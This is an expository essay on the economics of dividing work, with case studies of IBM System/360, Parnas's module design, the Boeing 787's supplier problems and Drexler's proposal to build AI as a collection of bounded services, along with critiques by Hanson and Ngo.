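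*y* = *A* × *H*^γ × *n*^θ − λ*n*^β

At the best team size, a small increase in *n* adds as much to the cost as to the gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ × *A* × *H*^γ × *n*^(θ−1) = βλ*n*^(β−1)

and therefore

*n* = (θ × *A* × *H*^γ / βλ)^(1/(β−θ))

This is a maximum if β is greater than θ, that is, if coordination costs rise faster with team size than the gains from specialising do.

For example, if *A* × *H*^γ = 10, θ = ½ and β = 1, net output per person is 10√*n* − λ*n*, and the best team size is (5/λ)².

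| Team size | Gross output per person | Net output, λ = 1 | Net output, λ = 0.5 |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| 25 | 50 | **25** | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | **50** |
| 400 | 200 | −200 | 0 |

Halving λ raises the best team size from 25 to 100, so each worker's share of the tasks falls from 4% to 1%. Net output per person doubles. Coordination also uses more output, rising from 25 units per person to 50, because the lower λ makes more coordination worthwhile. It takes half of gross output in both cases, since its share at the best team size always equals θ/β.

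If the market contains only 16 workers, its size limits the division of labour, as Smith thought. At λ = 1 the workers lose little output as a result, since a team of 16 produces 24 units per worker and a team of 25 would produce only one more unit per worker.

More knowledge also favours finer division. If *A* × *H*^γ doubles to 20 while λ stays at 1, the best team again has 100 members. Becker and Murphy cite American doctors, of whom probably no more than 15% were specialists in the nineteenth century and over 75% by the late twentieth. But they also note that doctors in Canada and Western Europe were much less specialised despite having access to the same medical science, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

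The model determines how many pieces to divide work into but not where to divide it, because it assumes that every task depends equally on the others. This leaves out the uneven pattern of strong and weak links that is central to Simon's account. That pattern does appear in one of Becker and Murphy's examples. A historian who studied only a few years would constantly have to consult colleagues about the years before and after, so it is more efficient to specialise in a longer, more self-contained period.

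### Passing on the rare problems

Most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease. Becker and Murphy argue that this is because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several doctors if paediatricians specialised more narrowly. Specialisation is more common for diseases that take extensive knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer.

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) turns this kind of arrangement into a general model. If matching problems with the people who can solve them is costly, production workers should learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others to specialised problem solvers. Garicano calls the result a knowledge-based hierarchy, in which people are at the top because they know how to handle exceptions.

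Suppose ten people answer a town council's telephones and take 1,000 calls a month. A week's training covers 95% of the calls, but the rest require a year's study of planning law. Training all ten people to handle every call would take more than ten years in total. Training them for the common calls and hiring one expert takes one year and ten weeks. The expert takes 50 half-hour calls a month, which add up to 25 hours. If half of all calls were difficult, they would take 250 hours, and the council would need a second expert. The arrangement works well only when hard problems are rare and the person who answers the phone can recognise them.

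Law firms work in a similar way. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that hierarchy raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%. They fitted a model to data on earnings and organisation, so the estimate depends on how much the model predicts the same lawyers would produce without a hierarchy.

### Reasons to keep tasks together

Economists write the cost of producing quantities *x* and *y* of two goods together as *C*(*x*, *y*). Economies of scope exist if

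*C*(*x*, *y*) < *C*(*x*, 0) + *C*(0, *y*)

which means that one producer of both spends less than two producers who make one each. *C*(*x*, 0) is the cost to a producer that makes only *x*, so it already includes whatever that producer gains by specialising.

Suppose the council's reports on electric buses and electric refuse lorries both require the same 8 days of reading about tariffs and batteries, and that the bus report takes another 22 days and the lorry report another 12. Two offices would need 30 + 20 = 50 days, but one office would need only 42. Separate specialists would have to cut their total time by 16% to match it.

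If a consultancy writes 20 reports of each kind and still has to do the reading only once, two separate offices need 448 + 248 = 696 days and a joint office needs 688. Specialists now have to save only a little over 1% of those days to match the joint office. *The Division of Labour and Increasing Returns to Scale* argues that Smith's principle about market size depends on such effects of scale on economies of scope, not on whether large producers have lower costs in general.

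Consecutive steps can also share something physical. Stigler mentions steel ingots, which save heat if the next process starts while they are still hot.

When two steps can be separated, a firm has to decide whether to do both or buy one. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate independent producers. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employee instead makes a single contract and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't know exactly what will need doing, which is more often a problem with labour than with goods. A firm therefore makes something itself when organising the work internally costs less than buying the result.

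Stigler used the Birmingham gun trade to argue against people who believed that transactions between firms are expensive and those within firms are free. *The Nature of the Firm*, a commentary with the same title as Coase's article, notes that better communications technology can lower both costs. It makes organising work over a wide area cheaper, which favours large firms, and makes prices easier to find, which favours small ones. Pin-making can be divided among eighteen workers in one firm or among eighteen firms, and Coase's theory concerns that choice rather than how finely to divide the work.

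### Efficiency or control

In his 1974 article *What Do Bosses Do?*, the economist Stephen Marglin denied that efficiency explains the fine division of labour in early industry. His argument concerned ordinary work such as pin-making, not the specialisation of surgeons or musicians, which he accepted. Tinel (2013), in *Why and how do capitalists divide labor?*, sets out Marglin's case against each of Smith's reasons.

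To save switching time, a worker only has to stay with one operation for days, not for life. If changing tools takes ten minutes, a worker who changes eighteen times a day loses three hours, but one who changes every morning loses only ten minutes. Marglin took the earnings of pin workers as a sign that their dexterity was nothing special. Smith himself thought that a life of simple operations makes people stupid, so such work is unlikely to encourage invention.

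Marglin argued that dividing the work made the employer indispensable. Under the putting-out system, merchants gave materials to people who worked at home. If each worker performed one step, only the merchant could combine the steps into something to sell. Employers later supervised workers in factories and got more work out of them, which raised output but not output per unit of effort. In *Knowledge and Power*, Marglin (1984) restates the thesis that the detailed division of labour gave capitalists control, rather than giving the whole population gains in efficiency.

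Paul Samuelson had already asked why, if the boss adds nothing, workers don't set up for themselves. Part of Marglin's answer was that specialisation kept them ignorant of the whole process. Tinel objects that this reverses cause and effect, because craftsmen knew the whole process when the putting-out system began. Tinel thinks they accepted the merchants' terms because they had no other way to survive. Berg describes outworkers who were nominally free to sell elsewhere but were tied to one master by debt.

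According to Berg, the historian David Landes defended the efficiency explanation, arguing that time lost between jobs did matter and that repetitive work gave other people ideas for machines. He also relied on Babbage's point that dividing work by skill makes goods cheaper. Oliver Williamson, an economist who developed Coase's ideas, attributed the factory's advantages to better organisation rather than better technology, because it improved quality control and saved on transport and stocks.

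Berg finds both Marglin and Landes too sweeping. In the East Midlands, where labour was plentiful, the putting-out system heavily exploited framework knitters. The early Lancashire cotton industry used the same system, but labour was scarcer there and workers had some control over the middlemen. This suggests that the division of work did not by itself determine who had power over whom.

Klein (2012), in *Do Bosses Matter?*, counters Marglin with a more recent study by Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton, which found that supervisors substantially affected their workers' productivity. This is good evidence that a capable boss is useful where bosses already exist, but it does not show why early employers divided the work as they did.

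Part of the dispute is about what efficiency means. In Tucker's example, the man and child together made only twice as many buttons as one person, but the cost of each button fell by nearly half. Landes could count that lower cost as a gain in efficiency, whereas Marglin wanted to see more output from the same labour.

### What carries over to machines

Each nail-maker needed years of practice to become skilled. A developer can train a program once and copy it, so they don't need to give every copy a narrow job just to save practice time. A language model also loses less time than a worker when it switches jobs. It can go from a calculation to a draft almost at once, though it still has to process the text it needs for the new job.

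Training remains expensive, but the developer can spread the cost over all the copies. If a specialised version costs $100,000 to train and saves two cents per use, it pays for itself after five million uses. Smith's limit still applies, since a specialised program needs a large enough market, just as a baker does.

Some coordination costs may shrink when the workers are copies of a program belonging to one company, because there are no wages to bargain over. The copies can still misinterpret instructions, as when Anthropic's subagents duplicated each other's searches. If separate companies supply the parts, someone also has to find the suppliers, agree on terms and check the results. The costs Coase described therefore matter to any comparison between AI services and specialised trades, such as the one in Eric Drexler's proposal for AI as a collection of services. When people and software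 share a job, as in several economic models from 2026, handoffs also take up human time.

Copying doesn't remove the need for shared knowledge, such as the electricity tariffs in the council's two reports. Developers of separate services have to build that knowledge into each one, or design an interface that lets one supply it to the other.

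## IBM System/360 and the Boeing 787: designing parts that can be made separately

A smith and a cook can easily agree on what a pot hook is, but the designers of a computer or an airliner may not know how its thousands of parts all affect one another. IBM and Boeing each tried to divide the work on such a product among separate teams. IBM announced System/360, a family of computers, in 1964. The hardware was a success, but the software was late. Boeing launched the 787 airliner in 2004, delivered the first one more than three years late, and bought back some of the work it had given to suppliers.

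### Six product lines become one

Around 1960, IBM sold separate lines of computers for science and for business, and a program written for one line would not run on another. The lines even stored numbers differently. The 1401 family used as many six-bit characters as a number needed, whereas the 650 family used words of a fixed length. A company that outgrew its computer might have to rewrite its programs as well as buy a new machine.

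According to Kim Clark and Carliss Baldwin, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000), the parts of each design depended so heavily on one another that engineers had to design every new computer from the ground up, and only new systems could use new technology. In 1961 IBM cancelled a planned 8000 series that would have been incompatible with its successful 1400 series. An internal task force then prepared the way for a single line of computers.

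Frederick Brooks, who managed the System/360 project, says in O'Reilly's *Case Study* that the boldest decision was to stop all further development of IBM's six existing computer lines. Competitors could then try to win IBM's customers with machines compatible with the old ones. History of Computer Communications' *The IBM System/360 and the Third Generation of Computing* puts the project's cost to IBM at an estimated $5 billion.

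### What the rules fixed and what they left open

The plan depended on separating how a computer behaves for a programmer from how engineers build it, which designers in the 1950s had treated as one problem. In *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964) use "architecture" to mean the computer as a programmer sees it, including what each instruction does and how the machine stores numbers.

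Compatibility meant that a valid program that ran on one model had to run on any other with at least the memory, devices and optional features the program needed, unless its logic implicitly depended on the machine's speed. IBM announced six models under these rules, and the fastest had about 50 times the performance of the slowest.

| Fixed for all models | Left to each model's engineers |
|---|---|
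| Sixteen general registers (small stores for numbers in use) of 32 bits each | Whether to build them from main memory, a faster local store or transistors |
| The result of every valid instruction | How many bits to process at once, from 8 in Model 30 to 64 in Model 70 |
| How a program starts a channel, which moves data to and from devices | Whether the channel has its own hardware or borrows the processor's |
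| A standard 29-line connection between a channel and a device's control unit | Which circuits to use on the processor's side |

Every model also had to enforce the rules, even rules that it could have done without. For example, a number of fixed length had to start at a memory position that was a multiple of its length. Small models could have handled other positions, but large ones could not. If small models had allowed this, customers would have written programs that failed on larger ones. So the hardware of every model detected the violation and interrupted the program.

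Sharing rules across models also required compromises. Fixed-length decimal numbers suited the large machines better, but IBM chose variable-length ones for all models, partly because its many small business customers had only recently learned to use them. According to a University of Auckland history, compatibility left each model open to competition from more efficient designs, and IBM had to release some incompatible versions.

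### Other firms attach their own parts

The rules that let IBM's teams work separately also helped its competitors. An outside firm could sell a disk drive without building a whole computer, as long as the drive worked with IBM's connection. *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) recounts that by the early 1970s, several firms sold storage and memory devices that customers could use in place of IBM's. These were always cheaper and often faster.

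IBM couldn't patent most of the connection rules, because they were simple protocols. It sued some of the firms for theft of trade secrets and mostly won, but the damages were small and many of the firms survived. Gene Amdahl, one of the system's architects, left to found a company that made compatible processors. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the wider computer industry, and about 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems.

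### The operating system

The architecture defined how software would use the hardware, but it didn't divide the software into modules. OS/360, the main operating system, was late, took more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate, as Brooks admits in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*.

One problem he describes came from shared storage. Managers limited how much memory each team's program could occupy, but not how often it could fetch something from a disk or drum. Teams that ran out of memory split their programs into pieces and fetched each piece when needed. This kept them within their limits, but all the programs had to share the same slow storage. An early simulation predicted that one compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, would process only five statements a minute.

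Brooks concluded that adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later. Experienced staff have to train the newcomers, and there are more people to keep informed. If everyone may need to talk to everyone else, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

Brooks also wanted every programmer to see the documentation for the whole system. Within six months it was roughly five feet thick, with about 150 pages of changes a day. The computer scientist David Parnas thought programmers should instead see as little as possible of one another's work. Brooks rejected this in 1975, but in the 1995 edition of his book he wrote that Parnas had been right.

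### Hiding decisions that may change

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, uses the example of a program that indexes titles. The program lists every rotation of each title, so "Wealth of Nations" also appears as "of Nations Wealth" and "Nations Wealth of". It then sorts the list alphabetically so that a reader can look up a title by any of its words.

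Parnas thought most programmers would divide this program according to the order of its steps. One module reads the titles and stores them in memory, a second lists the rotations, a third sorts them and a fourth prints the result. A fifth runs the others in turn. This works, but the modules pass one another tables in memory, so each depends on how the tables are laid out.

Parnas's alternative has a separate module for storing titles. Other modules can ask it for, say, the third character of the second word in line 7, but they can't see how it stores the text. The rotation and sorting modules answer requests in a similar way. Parnas compares the two designs on five decisions that a programmer might later want to change:

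| Decision that changes | Affected if modules follow the steps | Affected if modules hide decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the titles in memory | Every module | Title storage |
| Packing four characters into each memory word | Every module | Title storage |
| Listing where each rotation starts instead of storing it in full | Rotation, sorting, printing | Rotation |
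| Sorting everything before printing starts | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

Parnas's rule is therefore to start by listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of them from the other modules. Starting with a flowchart of the steps is almost always a mistake. The two designs could even produce identical finished programs, because they differ in how the designer divides the work.

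When modules hide their design decisions, they call one another much more often, which slows the program unless a special tool removes the extra calls. It is also easy to reveal too much. Parnas found that his own design specified the order in which the rotation module had to deliver the rotations. This needlessly ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start, which would have made separate sorting unnecessary.

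The example illustrates the rule but doesn't measure its benefit. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and Parnas says his view that the second design is easier to understand is subjective. The rule also requires designers to guess correctly what will change.

### Design rules in the dependency table

The design structure matrix, the dependency table from the bus report, shows how a rule fixed in advance can separate two teams. Suppose a processor team needs to know how fast a disk will send data, and the disk team needs to know how fast the processor can accept it. The table has a mark in each direction, and the teams have to keep consulting each other. If an architect first decides on the signals between the two devices, that decision gets its own row and column. Both teams then depend on it instead of on each other, so the marks between them disappear.

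Baldwin draws the design of a computer in this form. The design rules come first, followed by separate blocks for the drive system, main board, screen and packaging. The last block is testing and integration, which depends on all the others. Langlois pointed out that mistakes in the design rules tend to show up at this last stage.

Filling in the table takes a lot of work, because somebody has to list all the tasks and interview the people who do them, and those people may not realise what they rely on. The table also works best for a process that already exists, because nobody can yet say with confidence which marks belong in it for a new technology.

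### Modules as options

Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give three purposes of modular design: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to allow for an uncertain future. Their argument about uncertainty borrows the idea of an option from finance, where it means the right but not the obligation to do something. A new version of a module is an option because users can keep the old one if the new one is worse.

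In an example from Baldwin, engineers redesign all four parts of a computer, and each new part is equally likely to add $20 to the computer's value or subtract $20. If two parts turn out well and two badly, a computer whose parts can't be separated gains no value. If the computer is modular, its maker can use the two good new parts with the old versions of the other two, and its value rises by $40.

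All four parts of the inseparable computer turn out well one time in 16, for a gain of $80, and exactly three turn out well four times in 16, for a gain of $40. In every other case the maker does no better than keeping the old computer, so the expected gain is (80 + 4 × 40)/16 = $15. In the modular computer each part gains $20 half the time, so the expected gain for all four parts is 4 × $10 = $40.

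The maker can also try several versions and keep the best. With *k* versions of each part, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (½)^*k*, so the modular computer gains on average

80 × (1 − (½)^*k*)

The maker of the inseparable computer can only choose among *k* complete redesigns. Each has a 5/16 chance of gaining at least $40 and a 1/16 chance of gaining $80, so the average gain from the best one is

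40 × (1 − (11/16)^*k*) + 40 × (1 − (15/16)^*k*)

| Versions tried | Inseparable computer | Modular computer |
|--:|--:|--:|
| 1 | $15 | $40 |
| 2 | $26 | $60 |
| 3 | $34 | $70 |
| 4 | $40 | $75 |

The inseparable computer needs four complete redesigns to match what the modular one gains from a single new version of each part. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the experiments and of the design rules. Modularity isn't worth having with one version per part if the rules cost more than $25 per computer. Clark and Baldwin (2002) subtract both costs in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*. They also account for how visible a module is to the rest of the system, because changing a highly visible module forces changes elsewhere.

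In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth 25 times as much as a comparable inseparable one. Such figures depend on how widely the results of new designs vary, and Baldwin later acknowledged that nobody had found a way to estimate this for real products. The argument therefore shows when modularity becomes more valuable, but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much it is worth.

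It also assumes that users can reject a bad part. Baldwin contrasts this with production in which every step is essential, so the worst step limits the whole and more variation does harm. Building an airliner with a single supplier for each section is production of this kind, since one late section delays the whole aircraft.

### How Boeing divided the 787

Boeing planned to deliver the first 787 in May 2008. On earlier airliners, it had done most of the design itself and given suppliers detailed drawings. On the 787, it gave the main suppliers much of the detailed design as well as the manufacturing, and they paid a large share of their own development costs. Mitsubishi made the wings and Fuji the central box to which they attach. Kawasaki, Alenia, Vought and Spirit made sections of the fuselage, and a joint venture of Vought and Alenia put some of these together in South Carolina. The sections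 were supposed to reach Boeing's factory in Everett with their wiring and equipment already inside. Boeing hoped eventually to join them into an aircraft in three days.

In July 2007 Boeing showed the public the first 787. It looked finished but was largely an empty shell, held together partly by temporary fasteners. Sections had arrived without much of their equipment, and often without good records of what work remained. At first the nose didn't line up with the section behind it. Boeing had prepared its Everett plant for quick final assembly, but workers there now had to finish the suppliers' work, often out of the planned order.

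Another problem appeared in 2009, when tests damaged the composite structure where the wings join the body. Computer models had underestimated the stress there. Boeing had to reinforce the join and postponed the first flight from June to December.

All Nippon Airways received the first 787 in September 2011, 40 months late. *The Seattle Times* estimated that the programme had by then cost more than $32 billion. Early aircraft also cost far more to build than Boeing expected later ones to, and by early 2016 it had deferred over $28 billion of these production costs in its accounts. New airliners are always expensive to build at first, so only part of either sum was due to dividing the work badly.

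Boeing took some of the work back. It bought Vought's South Carolina factory in 2009 for $580 million in cash, and by the end of the year it also owned all of the neighbouring joint venture. For its next large airliner, the 777X, it decided to build the composite wings itself.

### Suppliers, supervision or new materials

In 2011 Jim Albaugh, who then ran Boeing's airliner business, blamed the problems on Boeing giving work to firms with no experience of the technology and not supervising them properly. He thought fixing them had cost much more than keeping the key technologies closer to home would have.

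The 787's materials may also explain its delay. About half of its structure by weight is composite, mostly carbon fibre in resin, and nobody had built the fuselage of a large airliner this way before. Boeing might well have been late even if it had done everything itself. The Airbus A350, which contains a similar share of composites, was also late. Airbus had planned the first delivery for 2013 and made it in December 2014. That delay was much shorter than the 787's, but Airbus could learn from Boeing's troubles, and it built the fuselage from panels rather than complete barrels.

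Separately made parts can fail to fit together even without outside suppliers or a composite fuselage. In 2006, workers assembling the Airbus A380 in Toulouse found that wiring from Hamburg didn't fit. Engineers at the two sites, both part of Airbus, had used different versions of the same design software. The mistake contributed to a delay of more than a year.

Boeing also suffered from a worldwide shortage of fasteners and an eight-week strike in 2008. Neither could account for most of a 40-month delay.

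The new materials and the division of work probably made each other's problems worse. Boeing had decades of experience with aluminium aircraft, so it knew much of what to tell suppliers. With composites, it had to divide the work before anyone knew all the ways one section could affect another. Baldwin warns that splitting a system this early can cause delays and even make the whole system fail. With closer supervision, Boeing would have found the unfinished sections sooner, but it might not have predicted the damage at the wing join.

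Boeing engineer John Hart-Smith had seen part of the danger by 2001, when he argued in a paper that outsourcing creates extra work because the company must plan in much more detail to make sure the parts fit at final assembly.

### Too many modules or too few

Designers who don't know the right way to divide a system have to guess, and they may split it into too many modules or too few. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated both errors in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (2004). Each simulated firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, which form five true modules with many links inside each module and a few between them. Each decision's contribution depends on that decision and those linked to it, and the firm's performance is the average of all 30 contributions.

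The firm's designers can't see the true modules. They divide the 30 decisions equally among teams, with anywhere from one team to 30. In every round, each team considers changing one of its decisions and makes the change if it improves the average for its own decisions. All the teams act at once, without considering how their changes affect the others.

Starting from an average of about 0.5, firms with the correct five teams reached 0.680 after 100 rounds. Firms with a single team reached only 0.663, because they could change only one decision per round, but they caught up by round 1,000. Firms with 30 teams rose at first and then went up and down between 0.565 and 0.575. Small mistakes in the number of teams hardly mattered, since the results for three and six teams were statistically indistinguishable from those for five.

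A firm can keep changing without improving when each team pursues only its own results. Suppose two teams each make one decision. The first does best when their choices match, and the second does best when they differ. Whenever one team improves its own result, it gives the other a reason to change. A single team responsible for both decisions would compare the combined results and stop at the best one.

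Ethiraj and Levinthal then let ten firms copy one another's better modules as well. Firms with the correct division reached 0.718 and most others reached between 0.69 and 0.71, but those with 15 or 30 teams barely improved. Having too many teams was safer than having too few only when firms copied modules and never changed them internally. The general advice is therefore to prefer too little division when in doubt.

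That advice depends on the model's assumption that a single team can correctly predict how any change will affect all 30 decisions. A real team responsible for an entire airliner would miss many effects, so the simulation probably makes keeping everything together look better than it is.

Intel made the opposite error with its Itanium processor. According to Ethiraj and Levinthal, separate groups designed the modules without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the project's leaders first combined the modules, the design was too big for Intel to manufacture economically. A new manufacturing process solved this, but then engineers who sped up the signals in one module kept upsetting the timing in others, and one change could affect the work of several hundred people.

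### Do organisations mirror their products?

According to the mirroring hypothesis, boundaries between teams or firms tend to match the boundaries between the modules they make. System/360 seems to fit, because IBM created new boundaries between the parts of its computers and separate firms then emerged to make some of those parts. But this is a single case, and other changes, such as cheaper chips, were transforming the industry at the same time.

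Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin later reviewed 142 cases and found mirroring in about two-thirds. Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Baldwin compared pairs of programs that did similar jobs, one written by a close-knit company team and the other by scattered open-source contributors. In every pair the open-source program was more modular. Measured by how far a change in one part could spread, the paired programs differed by up to a factor of six. People who seldom meet may have to write modular programs, or perhaps only modular programs attract many scattered contributors.

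The exceptions suggest that managers have some freedom. Two firms can design a single module together if they trust each other and exchange enough information, and a close-knit team can decide to make a modular product. Some firms buy parts from outside but still employ people who understand those parts in detail, which is often profitable. Such people are especially useful for a product as new as the 787, because the written specifications are likely to be incomplete.

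### Testing whether the parts interact weakly

Four conditions make it likely that separate teams can work on a task without constantly disturbing one another. Each can be tested on a trial run or on the records of similar work:

| Condition | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable interfaces | Count the changes to the shared rules after work starts, and the teams that each change affects | Programs from 1964 still ran on IBM machines more than 40 years later |
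| Few shared resources | Let one part exceed its share of memory, weight or space in a simulation, and see which other parts have to change | OS/360's teams overloaded the same slow storage |
| Errors that show locally | Take the faults that came to light at final assembly, and count how many the separate parts' own tests could have caught | A380 wiring met its drawings but didn't fit the aircraft |
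| Dependencies known before the split | Have each team list what it will need from the others, then compare the list with what it actually asks for | The stress at the 787's wing join exceeded predictions |

The last condition is the hardest to test on paper, because nobody can list a dependency they don't know about. It helps if the teams build one complete example before committing to the division, and record every question one team has to ask another. Some unexpected questions are normal the first time. If the second and third examples raise just as many new ones, the boundary is probably in the wrong place, or the work is still too unfamiliar to divide.

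## Eric Drexler's proposal for AI as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could outperform people at every task as a large collection of services rather than a single machine. Each service would do a bounded task, and some would build new services. He called this comprehensive AI services.

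Drexler wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to people who worried about a single system that could do any task, improve its own design and pursue goals in the wider world. Drexler calls such a system an AGI agent, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The term is narrower than "agent" in its current sense. It excludes a language model that only does the jobs people give it and stops when it has finished them.

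### From bounded tasks to a complete set

Drexler starts from what people want AI to do, such as drive a car, care for a patient or prove a theorem. He defines a service as a task performed for a client, who may be a person or another program. Most such tasks have limits. Translating a sentence may draw on a vast knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but the task ends when the sentence is translated. No single service needs every ability that AI could have.

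Drexler treats building AI services as a service too. The work includes finding out what the client wants, suggesting designs, testing the result and improving it after people have used it. In 2019 people still did most of this work, but programs could already search for better neural network designs. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can speed up every task in AI research. The technology could then improve faster and faster without any system rewriting itself.

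The system that learns can also be separate from the one that does the job. Developers of self-driving cars can collect experience from a whole fleet, train an improved driving program centrally, test it and send it to every car. A fleet of *N* cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car is 1/*N* of the total. Suppose a car needs a person's help the first time it meets each of 600 unfamiliar situations, and each takes ten minutes to resolve. A car that learned alone would need 100 hours of help. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that share what they learn, the average would be six minutes per car.

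Drexler argues that a wide enough set of services can do whatever an AGI agent could. If no existing service can do what a client asks, the development services build one that can. His claim is true largely by definition, because he uses "comprehensive" to mean what "general" means in AGI. Critics can still argue that nobody could build such a collection, or that it would be slower, more expensive or worse than a single system.

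The collection also needs a way to find the right service for each request. Drexler suggests describing requests and services as lists of numbers, so that similar ones are close together. A common measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a* as an arrow. Suppose each list has just two numbers, one for how much translation a job involves and one for how much law. A request to translate a contract might be (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity is 0.80 to an ordinary translation service at (1, 0), 0.60 to a legal research service at (0, 1) and 0.99 to a legal translation service at (0.7, 0.7). The legal translation service is the closest match, so it gets the job. If no service were close, the request would go to a service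 that builds services. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers.

Drexler concludes that there is no compelling practical reason to build an AGI agent. It would need all the same abilities as a collection of services, and its designers would have to fit them into one self-modifying system. He thinks such a system seems simple only because people imagine it as a closed box and forget how much has to happen inside. It would also be harder to direct, since one agent's goals would have to lead it to do every useful task and no harmful ones.

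### A design service at work

Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. Suppose the council has decided to buy electric buses and needs a charging depot. The council's officers discuss their wishes and sketches with one component, which turns them into a rough description. Another turns the description into exact requirements, such as having 40 buses charged by five in the morning. Further components propose layouts, simulate them, score the results and try again, while a library stores good solutions for later projects. The officers then compare the best designs, and other services help them look for risks.

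Drexler points out that human engineers organise design work in much the same way, and a single system would have to do the same tasks internally. He expects real components to be more specialised than those in his example, because designing a computer chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft.

People still make the important choices in this scheme. Drexler accepts that competition will force them to hand over decisions that depend on speed, as in missile defence and financial trading. But he thinks that quality matters more than speed in long-term plans, and that a system that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options. Senior decision makers could choose among these without giving up much, so he expects them to keep their authority.

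### Specialists inside a single network

Drexler also argues that broad ability generally comes from coordinating narrower abilities. A company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. Its chemists and accountants can train at the same time, since neither subject depends much on the other, and the manager of a chemical plant needs only limited knowledge of either.

Drexler accepts that end-to-end training is powerful, but expects developers to use it to train components. A system that drives well and makes witty conversation needs different inputs for the two jobs, and no obvious single score measures how well it does both. Training on one job alone can also leave gaps. For example, children rarely chase balls on roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a car may do better if it can draw on a separate model of how people behave.

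Drexler's most striking evidence comes from a translation network that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, called experts. During training the experts specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them these roles. Drexler takes this as a sign that dividing labour helps even when a task looks indivisible. But the experts were parts of one network, so no customer could buy one, test it on its own job or replace it with a competitor's. The example therefore supports specialisation without showing that the specialists have to be separate services.

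### What Drexler predicted and what he advised

Drexler says his proposal both describes how AI is developing and recommends how to develop it. He predicted that AI would automate AI research step by step, and that services would spread to nearly every task. He also predicted that services of superhuman quality would, or easily could, arrive before AGI agents of similar ability. He still thought people would probably build AGI agents unless something actively prevented it, because many people want to and advanced services would make it easier.

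Drexler advises developers to give systems bounded tasks, keep the systems that build AI separate from the systems they build, test components individually, and have competing systems criticise one another's work. He hoped developers would readily follow this advice because they already worked in roughly this way. If general systems turn out to be cheaper or better, the advice may still be sound, but developers who follow it will have to accept higher costs or worse performance.

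### The economy as a model for AI

The economist Robin Hanson traces the idea to a 1988 proposal by Drexler and Mark Miller. His *How Lumpy AI Services?* describes the proposal as a vision of computing in which small program modules have their own resources and property rights and provide services to one another. Such an economy can do far more than any of its members.

An AGI agent would be like one giant firm running the whole human economy. No such firm exists, because specialising is profitable and coordinating everything would be very costly. But where economies of scope are large, keeping different jobs together is more profitable, so we can't tell from the analogy how large an AI service should be. We also can't tell who should own the services, since Drexler thinks his model is compatible with both centralised and decentralised development.

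El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, add David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, according to which a weaker producer can still be useful to a stronger one. Suppose that in an hour, system A can check 10 contracts or translate 20 letters, and system B can check 2 contracts or translate 10 letters. A is better at both jobs. But for every 10 letters it translates, A checks 5 fewer contracts, while B checks only 2 fewer. It is therefore more efficient for A to check contracts and B to translate.

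This works for countries because a country can't make a second copy of its workforce. But a developer can run another copy of A whenever there is enough computing power, so the buyer only has to compare each system's price per letter. B is worth using if it is cheaper to run, not simply because A is busy.

An important argument against narrow jobs is that repetitive work can bore people and damage their health. El-Mhamdi and colleagues see no comparable harm to an algorithm.

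### Tasks that are hard to split

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, agreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that AI services would probably be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything better than people. But he doubted that services would remain competitive with unified systems after that.

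Ngo gives writing his own commentary as an example of a task that doesn't split. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Drexler can reply that services need not be small. He expects the structure of complex services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic", so one service could both understand the ideas and write about them. That answers Ngo's example, but a service that can understand any idea and write about it is already quite general.

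Ngo expects advanced AI to contain modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others. Systems that learn their own representations of information have already outperformed systems that use representations designed by people. Drexler partly allows for this, since he says that distinct components can still be closely integrated internally. Such integration may improve performance, but it makes the interfaces harder to inspect.

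### Shared abilities

People use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. Ngo thinks that if legal advice, planning and essay writing all require similar abilities, it would be more efficient to merge the services. A merged system might also pick up new tasks quickly, as people do, without retraining.

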